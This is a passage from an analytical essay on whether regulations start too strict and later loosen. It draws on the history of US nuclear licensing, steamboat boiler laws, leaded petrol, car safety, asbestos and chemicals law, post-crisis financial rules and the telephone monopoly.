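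They then examined the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor, whose direct costs more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed roughly 30 percent of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work, another 30 percent to research and redesign, and most of the rest to a decline in workers' performance that no rule directly required. Surveys from the period suggest how performance could decline. Workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, largely because they lacked tools and materials or too many crews were trying to work in the same place.

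The first 30 percent is the best available estimate of the direct effect of safety rules, but it doesn't apply to a whole plant, since direct containment costs were only 3 to 4 percent of the total in 1976 and 1987. It also leaves out some of the rules' effects on the containment building, because the redesign was partly for safety and constant inspections may have damaged morale. Crews installed steel and concrete much more slowly in 1980 than in 1979, just after Three Mile Island, and the timing suggests that safety rules may have played a part.

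But reactors in Finland and France have also run far over budget under other regulators, while Japan kept its costs stable from 1980 to 2011. At two recent American projects, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assumed, and paperwork alone is unlikely to explain that. Safety rules probably added a good deal to the cost of American reactors. AI Impacts' *nuclear power* reports that Devanney puts the cost of nuclear electricity at $70 to $120 per megawatt-hour and thinks better regulation would bring it down to $30 to $40. The construction data don't support a saving that large from regulation alone.

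### Loosening after half a century

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to speed up licensing. On 23 May 2025 President Trump went further and ordered the agency to revise its rules wholesale and to reconsider ALARA. He wanted the country to have 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100 in 2024.

The rules that the NRC completed in autumn 2026 mostly save time. The first major one, from October, lets companies support a licence application with test data from military and Energy Department reactors (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). A week later the agency set a target of about a year for most contested hearings and six months for the simplest. Many such hearings had taken several years. Applicants must still meet the same safety standards (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets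 Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In November the NRC told its independent safety committee to concentrate on novel designs and significant hazards (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). These changes are a relaxation, but they leave the substance of the safety rules largely unchanged.

The July proposal on radiation would keep the annual dose limits but replace ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") with a "graded approach", in which plants take more precautions as doses get closer to the limit. Workers could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed below it. The NRC would also raise its threshold for radioactive releases from 10 to 25 millirem a year (a millirem is a thousandth of a rem). The agency estimates that this would raise the risk of a fatal cancer over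 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 per 100 people exposed at those levels. It considered clarifying what "reasonable" means instead but, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), expected the arguments to continue.

Abolishing ALARA weakens the case for leaving the limit on workers' doses at 5 rem. International experts recommend that workers receive no more than 2 rem a year on average. The NRC declined to adopt that figure partly because workers' actual doses were already well below it, and ALARA helped to keep them there. Kathryn Higley, who heads the national council on radiation protection, told McDermott that the country may now need to move to the international standard.

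New evidence that radiation is less dangerous probably does not explain why the NRC changed its mind. Nuclear News reports that two large, continuing studies of radiation workers have so far supported a linear link between dose and some cancers, even at low doses. The NRC accepts that no agreed alternative to the linear model is ready for use. It cites decades of experience, but mainly of how people apply the standard. The bigger changes between its refusal in 2021 and its proposal in 2026 were that the president wanted more reactors and the AI boom needed electricity. As with the motor car in 1896, the drawbacks of the restriction seem to have grown more than the estimate of the danger fell.

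American nuclear power offers little support for the claim that rules start too strict and relax with experience. Its rules were relatively light at first, tightened for about two decades, and began to loosen seriously only when President Trump ordered it. The ratchet view fits better, but it doesn't explain why the NRC declined to tighten its radiation rules. Staff worked for more than a decade on bringing them closer to newer international advice, but the commissioners rejected a lower limit for workers in 2012, and the agency dropped the project in 2016. The first major rule change took only 17 months after Trump's order, so the legal burden of changing rules can't explain most of the fifty-year wait. For most of that time, nobody with enough power seems to have wanted looser rules enough to push them through.

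The rules' eventual loosening is weak support for the overshoot claim, because almost any rule will loosen within fifty years. The length of the wait also affects whether a rule was worth adopting. In the earlier example, a rule costs 10 units a year and is expected to save 20. If the research that settles the matter takes five years, a legislature that adopts the rule immediately gains an expected 50 units over one that waits. But there is a 90% chance that the research is reassuring, and the rule then wastes 8 units a year until someone repeals it. The expected loss is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 units for each year that repeal is delayed after the research.

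If the legislature repeals the rule within about seven years of the research, adopting it early was still the better choice. If repeal takes 45 years, the expected loss is 324 units, and the legislature should have waited, even though the evidence at the start justified the rule. The calculation assumes that a legislature that waited would act promptly if the research found harm.

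## The case that rules come late and stay weak

Waiting for research before regulating makes sense only if the legislature will act if the research finds harm. Many writers on technology and public health doubt that it will. They think governments usually regulate too little for too long, as one would expect from Wansley's account of slow-moving American agencies.

In the earlier example, alarming research would raise the expected harm to 0.91 × 200 = 182 units a year, while a rule would cause a loss of 10. The research has a 10 percent chance of being alarming, so each year of delay in adopting a rule after it adds an expected loss of 0.1 × (182 − 10) = 17.2 units. Each year of delay in repealing a needless rule adds an expected loss of 7.2. So if governments are as slow to adopt needed rules as they are to drop needless ones, regulating early leads to a smaller expected loss from delay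 than waiting for the research.

### Why rules might come late

The Collingridge dilemma attributes late rules to entrenchment. While people are still learning about a technology's harms, they build businesses, habits and other technologies around it. Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that by the time the need for change is clear, change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming".

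People often take this as an argument for strict early rules. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), an essay on a blog that opposes most internet regulation, criticizes the dilemma for coming with pre-emptive control as its implicit solution. But Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge proposed different remedies. He cared less about how strict the first rule was than about whether people could still correct it. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes, and stop any one technology from becoming too entrenched. For example, many small power plants leave more room for a change of mind than a few enormous ones.

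The "pacing problem" is the idea that technology changes faster than law can. Larry Downes, quoted by the Technology Liberation Front, stated it as a law: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on the problem. One of its examples is privacy law, where legislators write rules for a technology as it stands, and the technology has changed by the time the rules apply.

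But a rule that fits badly can be too strict as easily as too weak. Dickinson uses the pacing problem to argue against early legislation, since a rule aimed at one form of online deception may be useless or harmful by the time it takes effect. The speed of technology also doesn't seem to be the main cause of late rules. If it were, the longest delays should involve the technologies that changed fastest, but the best-known delays involve things that hardly changed.

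### Steamboats, 1824 to 1871

Steamboats made travel on American rivers fast and cheap, but their boilers often exploded. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people. Congress failed to pass a bill for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826, and five other states passed similar laws over the next decade. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws were nearly useless because they covered only travel within a single state.

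After an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. By 1836 they had disproved several popular theories, including one that water in a hot boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen.

Congress passed its first safety law only after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people. The Senate had already approved a bill, and it became law ten weeks after the disaster. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required boiler inspections every six months by people the local federal judge considered "skilled and competent", but it didn't specify a test or a maximum pressure. The owner paid the inspector $5 a visit, and many inspections were perfunctory or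 fraudulent.

The Act also treated any explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing, so the rule was a weaker threat than it should have been. One could have predicted from Shavell's criteria that liability would fail here.

One provision, which required crews to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, may have made explosions more likely. On most boats, the pump that fed the boiler stopped with the paddle wheels, so the open valve let steam escape with no water to replace it. The metal above the falling waterline could then overheat and weaken. Most explosions happened at or near docks. Critics were blaming the new rule within a year.

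Congress tried again in August 1852, after another run of disasters. Inspectors now had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and the working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Boats needed a locked safety valve that the crew couldn't tamper with, and engineers and pilots needed licences. Many western boat owners supported the change, partly because the government would now pay for inspections. At their urging, Congress also loosened liability by dropping the presumption of negligence.

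*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates explosions and deaths per mile travelled on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860 to test whether the laws worked. Its figures imply about 1,190 deaths from boiler explosions in the eight years to 1852 and about 580 in the next eight, although traffic grew by more than 70 percent.

Steamboat travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, as builders improved their boilers. Shortly before 1852, many boats also acquired a separate pump that kept feeding the boiler while the boat was stopped. Estimates that allow for the long-term trend imply that the 1852 Act cut the explosion rate by about 65 percent. The 1838 Act had no significant effect. If the 1852 rules would have worked equally well in 1838, the fourteen-year delay led to roughly 1,000 additional deaths on those rivers.

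Langlois and colleagues are less critical of the early years. They argue that the system wasn't out of control, and that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. They also note that the risk per mile of dying in a boiler explosion was of the same order as that of dying in a car during most of the twentieth century, though this is reassuring only if the risk in cars was acceptable.

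The obstacles to regulating steamboats were more political than technical. Many Americans thought the federal government had no business interfering with private property, and that owners had reason enough to protect their own boats. The pacing problem can't explain the delay, because the standard western steamboat engine had essentially reached its final form by the end of the 1830s, and Congress still spent the next decade failing to regulate it.

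Even the stricter Act depended on local officials to enforce it. In 1853 an engineer complained in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that politicians had replaced some of the best supervising inspectors with men who knew nothing about steamboats. On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. *Written in Blood* (Voulgaris, 2026) reports that the boat's legal capacity was 376 passengers and that its captain had refused to wait for full repairs to a damaged boiler. As many as 1,800 people died, about three times the toll of all the boiler explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860.

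In 1871 Congress gave the inspection service a central office in Washington and empowered it to license masters and mates and revoke their licences. Inspectors could also limit passenger numbers. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is The Latest In A Series Of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) reports that in the thirty years after the 1852 Act, steamboat deaths fell from one in about 55,000 passengers to one in 1.7 million. But enforcement could still fail badly. In 1904 the *General Slocum* caught fire in New York a month after passing inspection, and more than 1,000 people died.

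The rules came late and were weak for fourteen years, but then they got stronger. From 1838 onwards the sequence looks like a ratchet, in which Congress added requirements after each disaster and mostly kept them. Rules that start from almost nothing can tighten for decades before they overshoot, and few people would say these ended in overregulation.

### Leaded petrol

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and its 2001 predecessor collect histories of hazards that governments were slow to control. Leaded petrol was one of the hazards they took longest to control. In the early 1920s General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. The company's chief chemist, Thomas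 Midgley, replied that streets would probably be almost free of lead, but admitted he had no experimental data.

*Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, recounts how five workers at a New Jersey plant died within about a week in October 1924, several after violent hallucinations. New York State then banned leaded petrol. At a federal conference in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would spread so gradually that leaded petrol would be almost universal "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". The manufacturer, Ethyl, suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated.

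The committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline. In 1926 the Public Health Service recommended a limit on the lead in each gallon. Ethyl readily accepted the limit, and no binding rule followed.

These first few years fit the strict-then-looser path well. Sales stopped, reassuring evidence arrived, and sales resumed. The relaxation looks like learning by the earlier test for telling learning from industry pressure, since the evidence came first. But the evidence was far too limited. The committee warned that longer exposure might still cause slow poisoning, and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government didn't, and for the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors funded all the research. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded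 petrol, on the grounds that it was entirely safe.

Needleman and Gee say that companies and officials often treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there is no harm. Here the lack of a rule left research to the companies selling the product, and they had little reason to look for harm. The opposite complaint is that a strict rule can block the research that would justify relaxing it.

In the 1960s the geochemist Clair Patterson and other independent scientists showed that the amounts of lead in people's bodies were far above natural levels. The Environmental Protection Agency issued its first rules on leaded petrol in 1973. By then carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, and lead ruins the converters. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, health wasn't the main political reason for the rules. The United States didn't ban leaded petrol for road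 vehicles until 1996. Britain accepted in 1983 that leaded petrol should go, but took another 17 years to remove it from sale.

The length of the delay depends on what counts as good evidence. The first binding federal rule came 48 years after the 1925 conference, and the ban came 71 years after it. But Henderson was making a forecast in 1925, and nobody had yet shown harm at the doses people breathed in the street. The first rule came only eight years after Patterson's main paper in 1965. Needleman's influential study, which linked modest lead exposure to children's performance at school, appeared in 1979, after the first rules. Regulators look less slow when the delay is measured from these later studies, but the evidence might have come decades sooner if the government had done the research its own committee asked for.

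### Cars and industrial chemicals

By the mid-1960s about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, and no federal safety standards governed the design of cars sold to the public. In 1942 Hugh DeHaven had published a study of people who survived falls of 50 to 150 feet, concluding that the body can survive enormous forces if something spreads them out. Researchers at Cornell then studied how people were injured inside crashing cars, and in 1955 a surgeon, Hunter Shelden, writing in the American Medical Association's journal, called for seat belts, safer steering wheels and stronger roofs. Carmakers and many officials preferred to blame bad drivers.

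A few states acted before Congress did. Wisconsin, for example, required front seat belts from the 1962 model year. Congress followed in 1966, the year after Ralph Nader attacked the industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and the first general standards took effect in January 1968. That was 26 years after DeHaven's study and 13 years after Shelden's article.

National Safety Council figures reproduced by Langlois and colleagues suggest that cars could become safer without federal design rules, but that the rules also helped. Deaths per mile fell by about two-thirds between the mid-1920s and 1957. They fell by only 8 percent in the decade to 1967, then by 39 percent in the decade to 1977. The new standards don't explain all of the later drop, because Congress also imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph in 1974.

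In 1976 Congress passed a broad law on industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act, that turned out to be very hard to use. It let about 62,000 chemicals stay on the market without new safety tests. To restrict one of them, the EPA had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome adequate remedy.

Asbestos showed how demanding this was. The epidemiologist Richard Doll published strong evidence in 1955 that it caused lung cancer in factory workers. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, after a decade of work. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban because the agency hadn't shown that milder measures would be inadequate. The judges also doubted that every part of the ban was worth the money. They noted that the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost about $250 million, and that swallowed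 toothpicks would probably kill more than twice as many people as those bans would save. If the judges were right, parts of the ban would have overshot even though asbestos was one of the best-documented hazards in industry.

After that defeat the EPA largely gave up trying to ban existing chemicals under the Act. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" test and ordered the agency to evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos the country still imported, but gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to stop using it. By the end of that year it had also issued final rules on four more of the first ten chemicals it chose to evaluate. In September 2025 it proposed to judge each use of a chemical separately, which would make it easier to leave some uses unregulated. In 2026, fifty years after the original Act, the great majority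 of the chemicals Congress exempted still haven't had a full evaluation.

The table counts the delays in the United States, using two starting dates where the choice matters.

| Harm | Good evidence | First binding national rule | Delay | Stronger rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1824 | 1838 | 14 years | 1852 | 28 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 or 1965 | 1973 | 48 or 8 years | 1996 (ban) | 71 or 31 years |
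| Unsafe car design | 1942 or 1955 | 1968 | 26 or 13 years | The same rules | 26 or 13 years |
| Asbestos | 1955 | 1971 (workplace limits) | 16 years | 2024 (chrysotile ban) | 69 years |

### Harms chosen with hindsight

These cases have the selection problem described earlier, since all the harms turned out to be real. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume includes asbestos, benzene, PCBs and mad cow disease, and it is unsurprising that governments should have acted on those sooner. The agency took this objection seriously, and in its 2013 volume Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms and found few.

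A list of true alarms can still help show how long governments take to act when a danger is real, and those are the right cases to study because hesitation does harm only in them. The bigger problem is that historians choose scandalous delays and rarely write about hazards that officials noticed and fixed within two years. The delays in the table are therefore probably longer than average. Recent cases such as social media don't solve this problem, because people still disagree about how much harm there is.

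*Social Control of Technological Risks* covers a wider set of cases and is more hopeful, arguing that rich countries have controlled most of their environmental and safety risks remarkably well since the 1970s. Advocates of regulation often fail in their first attempt or two. But as a polluting industry grows, its harm becomes harder to dismiss, and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. Steamboats and cars fit this pattern, which suggests that the claim that rules come late is stronger than the claim that they stay weak.

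Catching up works less well when the damage is lasting. Children's blood lead fell quickly once countries phased out leaded petrol, but lead remains in the soil, and Needleman and Gee report that most of its effects on children are permanent. Officials in 1925 couldn't have known how bad those effects would be, but they knew that lead accumulates in the body. Midgley himself had praised alcohol as a knock-free fuel in 1921, though he worried about its price. The conference never discussed alternatives. A workable substitute lowers the cost of a ban, *C* in the inequality *pH* > *C*, so even a modest probability of harm could have justified keeping leaded petrol off the market while someone did the research.

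## The case that loosening follows industry influence and fading attention

A rule can also loosen while the danger stays the same. Several writers agree that governments regulate strictly after an alarm and relax the rules later, but they attribute the relaxation to fading attention and lobbying rather than reassuring evidence. If they are right, the early rule may have been sensible and weakening it a mistake.

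### Fading attention and ageing agencies

The best-known account of how public interest fades is the five-stage "issue-attention cycle" that the American economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). In the first stage, a problem is already serious, but only experts and a few interest groups worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. In the third stage, people realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. They then get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. In the last stage, the problem attracts only occasional attention.

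In Grady and Castro's panic cycle, fear fades because the predicted harms don't come, whereas in Downs's cycle it can fade while the problem is still largely unsolved. But Downs wrote that the agencies and programmes set up at the peak of public interest "almost always persist" after that interest fades.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. In five policy areas, these changes were on average 66 percent more frequent after the peak decade than before it, although in transport they hardly rose, from about 20 a decade to 22. The figures count changes to organisations and don't measure how strict regulation was, so an agency that survived but stopped enforcing its rules would look the same as one that enforced them vigorously.

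The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that agencies weaken with age. He described their life cycle as gestation, youth, maturity and old age, and called maturity a "process of devitalization". Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, objects that this makes the decline sound internal to the agency, when Bernstein was describing how the regulated firms take it over.

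Forty years earlier, Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, had suggested how an agency might decline without being captured by the industry it regulates. A legislature creates an agency when it cares about a problem. As other problems arise, the legislature can't expand its own capacity much, because bargaining gets harder as the number of legislators grows, so it supervises the older agencies less. Posner conceded that this decline might be hard to distinguish from capture.

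There is little evidence for a life cycle of either kind. Posner points out that the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 supported the railways' cartels and that later amendments seem to have favoured the railways less, which is the reverse of Bernstein's sequence. Weingast (1978) compared several agencies' budgets with the predictions of rival models and tentatively ruled out the life cycle, because groups other than producers had visibly influenced Congress.

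### Capture doesn't always mean looser rules

Capture occurs when a regulator or legislature serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. The idea is most closely associated with the economist George Stigler, who argued in a 1971 article that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article.

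ProMarket (2021) traces part of Stigler's argument to Mancur Olson, an economist who studied why some groups organise better than others. If relaxing a rule saved ten banks $100 million a year each and cost 200 million people $10 a year each, the public would lose $2 billion a year and the banks would gain only $1 billion. But each bank would gladly spend $5 million to get the change, while hardly anyone would give up an evening to oppose it for the sake of $10.

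Industry influence can also keep a rule strict. Truckers and airlines supported price and entry rules that protected them from competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman extends the point to rules with real benefits for health or safety. Large drug companies can afford the required trials more easily than small ones, and the costs of the 2010 banking reforms drove many smaller banks out of business. A captured regulator might refuse to loosen a rule that the biggest firms like, so capture theory alone doesn't predict that strict rules will relax.

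### Coffee's regulatory sine curve

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), the Columbia law professor John Coffee combines Downs's account of fading attention with Olson's account of organised minorities to describe a "Regulatory Sine Curve". In his account, investors are normally too scattered to compete with the financial industry. After a crash, ambitious politicians organise them, and Congress passes a law. Then the anger subsides, but the industry keeps lobbying. Agencies write the detailed rules cautiously and enforce them weakly, and eventually Congress scales back the law itself.

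Coffee thinks rules against systemic risk, the danger that one bank's collapse will bring down others, are especially vulnerable to loosening. They restrain lending, and borrowers want easy credit as much as bankers do. Even groups that usually speak for investors may side with the banks.

Coffee traces the pattern back to Britain's Bubble Act of 1720, which banned joint-stock companies without a royal charter. He describes it as an overreaction to the collapse of the South Sea Company's shares. The Act is a poor first example because Parliament passed it in June 1720, before the shares collapsed, and because, as Coffee notes, the company supported it to keep out competitors. The American laws that followed the 1929 crash fit the pattern better, although they survived largely untouched for about half a century.

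### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals bankrupted several large companies. One section required auditors to report on whether a company's management had properly assessed its internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate. In 2004 the new regulator of auditors interpreted this as requiring a full audit of the controls, which was very expensive for small companies. The regulator later softened its standard. Congress exempted the smallest companies in 2010 and many newly listed ones in 2012.

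The 2010 exemption was part of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the 2008 financial crisis. Congress therefore relaxed an earlier crisis law when Coffee's curve should have been near its peak.

Dodd-Frank created a consumer protection agency for finance, barred banks from most trading on their own account (the Volcker rule), and put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under closer supervision. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) reports that Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018, which freed about two dozen banks from the closer supervision, and that regulators proposed to widen the Volcker rule's exemptions. Enforcement also fell, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bringing 15 new actions against public companies in the first half of 2018, 67 percent fewer than a year earlier.

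His best example is a rule on bankers' bonuses that never took effect. Many observers blamed the crisis partly on bonuses that rewarded bankers for risky deals before the losses appeared. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still paid $5.33 billion in bonuses. Dodd-Frank required regulators to restrain such pay. Their 2011 proposal would have made the largest banks hold back part of senior executives' bonuses for several years, but it largely let each bank decide which other employees to cover. The industry still objected. Regulators tried again in 2016, but the Trump administration shelved the effort.

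Coffee accepted that some of the relaxation was reasonable. He thought the internal-control audits were too costly for small companies and that the $50 billion threshold was probably too low. But he worried that $250 billion was too high, because Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, would have fallen between the two thresholds.

### Romano's reading of the same laws

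Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks the mistakes came at the start. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), she argues that a crisis forces legislators to act before anyone understands what caused it, so they use whatever proposals advocates already have. Congress copied the internal-control provision from a 1991 law on banks, and by her account nobody analysed whether it suited every public company. Dodd-Frank then left agencies to write 398 rules. Four years later, they had finished about half and had yet to propose another quarter. She suspects that legislators delegate so much because they can take credit for acting and blame the agency if something goes wrong.

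When a crisis law is loosened, both Coffee and Romano can cite it as support, because the pattern looks the same whether industry wore down a good law or Congress corrected a bad one. They disagree more about what happens if nobody intervenes. Coffee expects the law to erode, while Romano expects its flaws to last because American government offers so many ways to block a repeal. She calls the long-run result a "one-way regulatory ratchet". Congress first cut back the internal-control audits eight years after Sarbanes-Oxley, and it raised the bank threshold eight years after Dodd-Frank. Coffee calls the Sarbanes-Oxley change quick, while Romano cites the eight years as evidence that Congress is slow.

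Romano proposes a sunset clause, which would end a crisis law after five or six years unless Congress renewed it. A panel of independent experts would first review the law against criteria written into it, and Congress would have to vote on their recommendation. In the 1970s, 35 American state legislatures adopted similar sunset reviews of their agencies. She judges the results good on balance, although no major agency closed and several states dropped the reviews because they took too much time.

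Coffee objects that the industry would dominate the review. Romano replies that unions, pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers also lobby constantly, that businesses are often divided, and that public hearings are harder to dominate than the obscure process of writing rules. She also calls him inconsistent for saying both that agencies fix bad provisions and that they gut good ones. But an agency under pressure could easily do both. Banks complain about expensive rules whether or not the rules are useful, so an agency that gave in to them would remove some useful rules along with some useless ones.

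The dispute over sunsets depends partly on what happens when Congress is deadlocked. In the earlier example, once the research is done, the expected loss is 7.2 units a year from keeping a needless rule and 17.2 from letting a needed one lapse. The 10-unit difference equals the rule's expected net gain per year when the legislature adopted it (*pH* − *C*, or 20 − 10). If deadlock is equally likely whatever the research finds, letting the rule lapse is therefore the worse default whenever the rule was worth adopting. Romano could answer that crisis laws often weren't worth adopting, and that a compulsory vote would make deadlock less likely.

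### Telling learning from lobbying

Three facts can help separate the two explanations, though none is decisive alone: who asked for the change, what new evidence they cited, and whether the harm came back. Carpenter (2014) warns in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that scholars have great difficulty demonstrating capture and that much of their evidence consists of partial correlations.

An industry request for relief is the least informative evidence that a rule is needless, because firms want relief from useful rules too. Suppose firms ask for relief from 95 percent of needless rules and 90 percent of useful ones. A request then raises the odds that a rule is needless by only about 6 percent. A request from people with nothing to gain would be stronger evidence. Barney Frank, for whom Dodd-Frank is partly named, agreed that the law's $50 billion threshold was too low, but by 2015 he was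 on the board of Signature Bank, which had a financial interest in where it was set.

New evidence is more useful, especially if it concerns the danger as well as the cost. Small companies could show that the internal-control audits cost far more than expected, which counts as learning but doesn't show that fraud was less of a threat. The rules on bonuses never took effect, so experience with them could not have shown that they were unnecessary.

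In one of Romano's examples, the SEC loosened a rule almost entirely because of evidence. From 2004 it ran a randomised experiment that lifted a restriction on short selling, which means betting that a share's price will fall, for some shares but not others. The results led it to abolish the restriction in 2007. In 2010, amid alarm after the financial crisis and under pressure from opponents of the change, it brought back a limited version.

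The best support for Coffee's argument is the return of harm in 2023, when three banks failed after the 2018 law had loosened the rules for banks of their size. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, and its chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 for a higher threshold. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day. Signature and First Republic failed within two months.

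The Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's managers and the Fed's own slow supervisors, but also the weaker standards and gentler supervision that followed the 2018 law. The old rules might not have saved the bank, because it had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and the main official stress tests of those years assumed a recession with low rates. However, the review estimated that in December 2022 the bank would have fallen about 9 percent short on the old test of how much cash it could raise quickly.

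If experience were driving the rules, regulators should have tightened them after the 2023 bank failures. In July 2023 they did propose to raise capital requirements for large banks by about 16 percent. The industry campaigned against the plan, the Federal Reserve offered to cut the increase roughly in half, and regulators never adopted it. In November 2025 they loosened a limit on the largest banks' borrowing, effective April 2026. They argued that the limit had an unwanted side effect, discouraging banks from holding safe government bonds. The 2023 failures gave no reason to think that banks had become less fragile.

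A longer record shows a similar pattern. *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018) examines ten famous financial booms and busts since the 18th century and finds that deregulation preceded every crisis since 1825. It also reports that critics have called some of the rules adopted afterwards excessive, so the same cycle can include both overshoot and reckless loosening. But the sample leaves out deregulation that no crisis followed, so it can't show how often loosening leads to one. Dagher attributes the loosening partly to lobbying and partly to voters, who grow more confident in finance during a boom, and to the politicians who respond to them. Some of those politicians may sincerely believe that the calm years have shown the rules to be unnecessary, which is the prevention problem again.

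### Why Europe didn't retreat

By 2018 the United States was undoing its post-crisis rules, but Europe had not followed and was planning stronger enforcement against money laundering. Coffee suggests that the difference is political. In the United States, one party can control both Congress and the presidency, so lobbyists can change the law by winning over that party's leaders. No party has that much control over the European Union, and winning over the French or German government isn't enough. This division of power also made Europe slower to adopt the reforms.

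This comparison counts against learning as the main cause of the American rollback. American and European regulators could read the same research on bank failures, so reassuring evidence should have loosened the rules in both places, as it seems to have done with gene splicing. But Coffee concedes that Europe had arguably done less to begin with, so it had less to undo. He also warns that Europe might be later in the same cycle. In 2024 and 2025 the European Union twice postponed new capital rules for banks' trading, partly because the United States had not adopted its own version and European banks feared losing business to American ones.

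## Was early strictness the thing that was relaxed? Telephones and telecommunications

The end of the American telephone monopoly is one of the most famous deregulations of a technology, but it doesn't support the claim that rules start too strict, because the rules it removed were not an early overreaction to the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and the federal government hardly regulated it for almost sixty years.

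### Fifty-eight years before the strict rules

Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of small companies and farmers' cooperatives then strung their own wires, and by 1907 they had about half the country's telephones. A few states had regulated telephones before the patents expired. Indiana capped telephone rents at $3 a month in 1885, but the local Bell company closed exchanges in response, and the legislature repealed the cap in 1889. The cap looks like a small overshoot, though the complaint was about a patent holder's prices, not danger.

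In 1910 Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, power over interstate telephone rates, but the commission barely used it. AT&T, the parent company of the Bell System, went on buying rivals, and in 1921 Congress let regulators exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law. Strict federal regulation came only with the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and required companies to get permission before building new interstate lines.

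The main justification was that telephone service was a natural monopoly, meaning that one company could supply the whole market more cheaply than two. Yoo (2012), in *A Clash of Regulatory Paradigms*, traces the idea back at least to John Stuart Mill. Suppose a network of wires costs $100 million a year and each customer costs another $50 to serve. One company with a million customers spends $150 per customer. If two companies split those customers evenly, each spends $250 per customer, because each needs its own wires. It is then cheaper to have one company and let officials limit its prices.

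But if a new technology cuts the cost of a network to $10 million, one company spends $60 per customer and two spend $70. Competition is then worthwhile if it saves each customer more than $10 a year through lower profits or better management. The case for the monopoly therefore depended on the technology. Even in 1910 that case may have been weaker than AT&T said, since rivals had been growing quickly. However, their networks often didn't connect, and some businesses needed two telephones.

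### A plastic cup and a microwave tower

The FCC also let AT&T forbid customers to attach any device that AT&T hadn't supplied. *An Elephants' Graveyard* (Langlois 2021), a history of American deregulation, describes the case of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped on to the receiver to reduce background noise. AT&T's technicians threatened to disconnect people who used one. The company argued that attachments endangered the telephone system, and the FCC agreed. In 1956 a federal appeals court overruled the FCC, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

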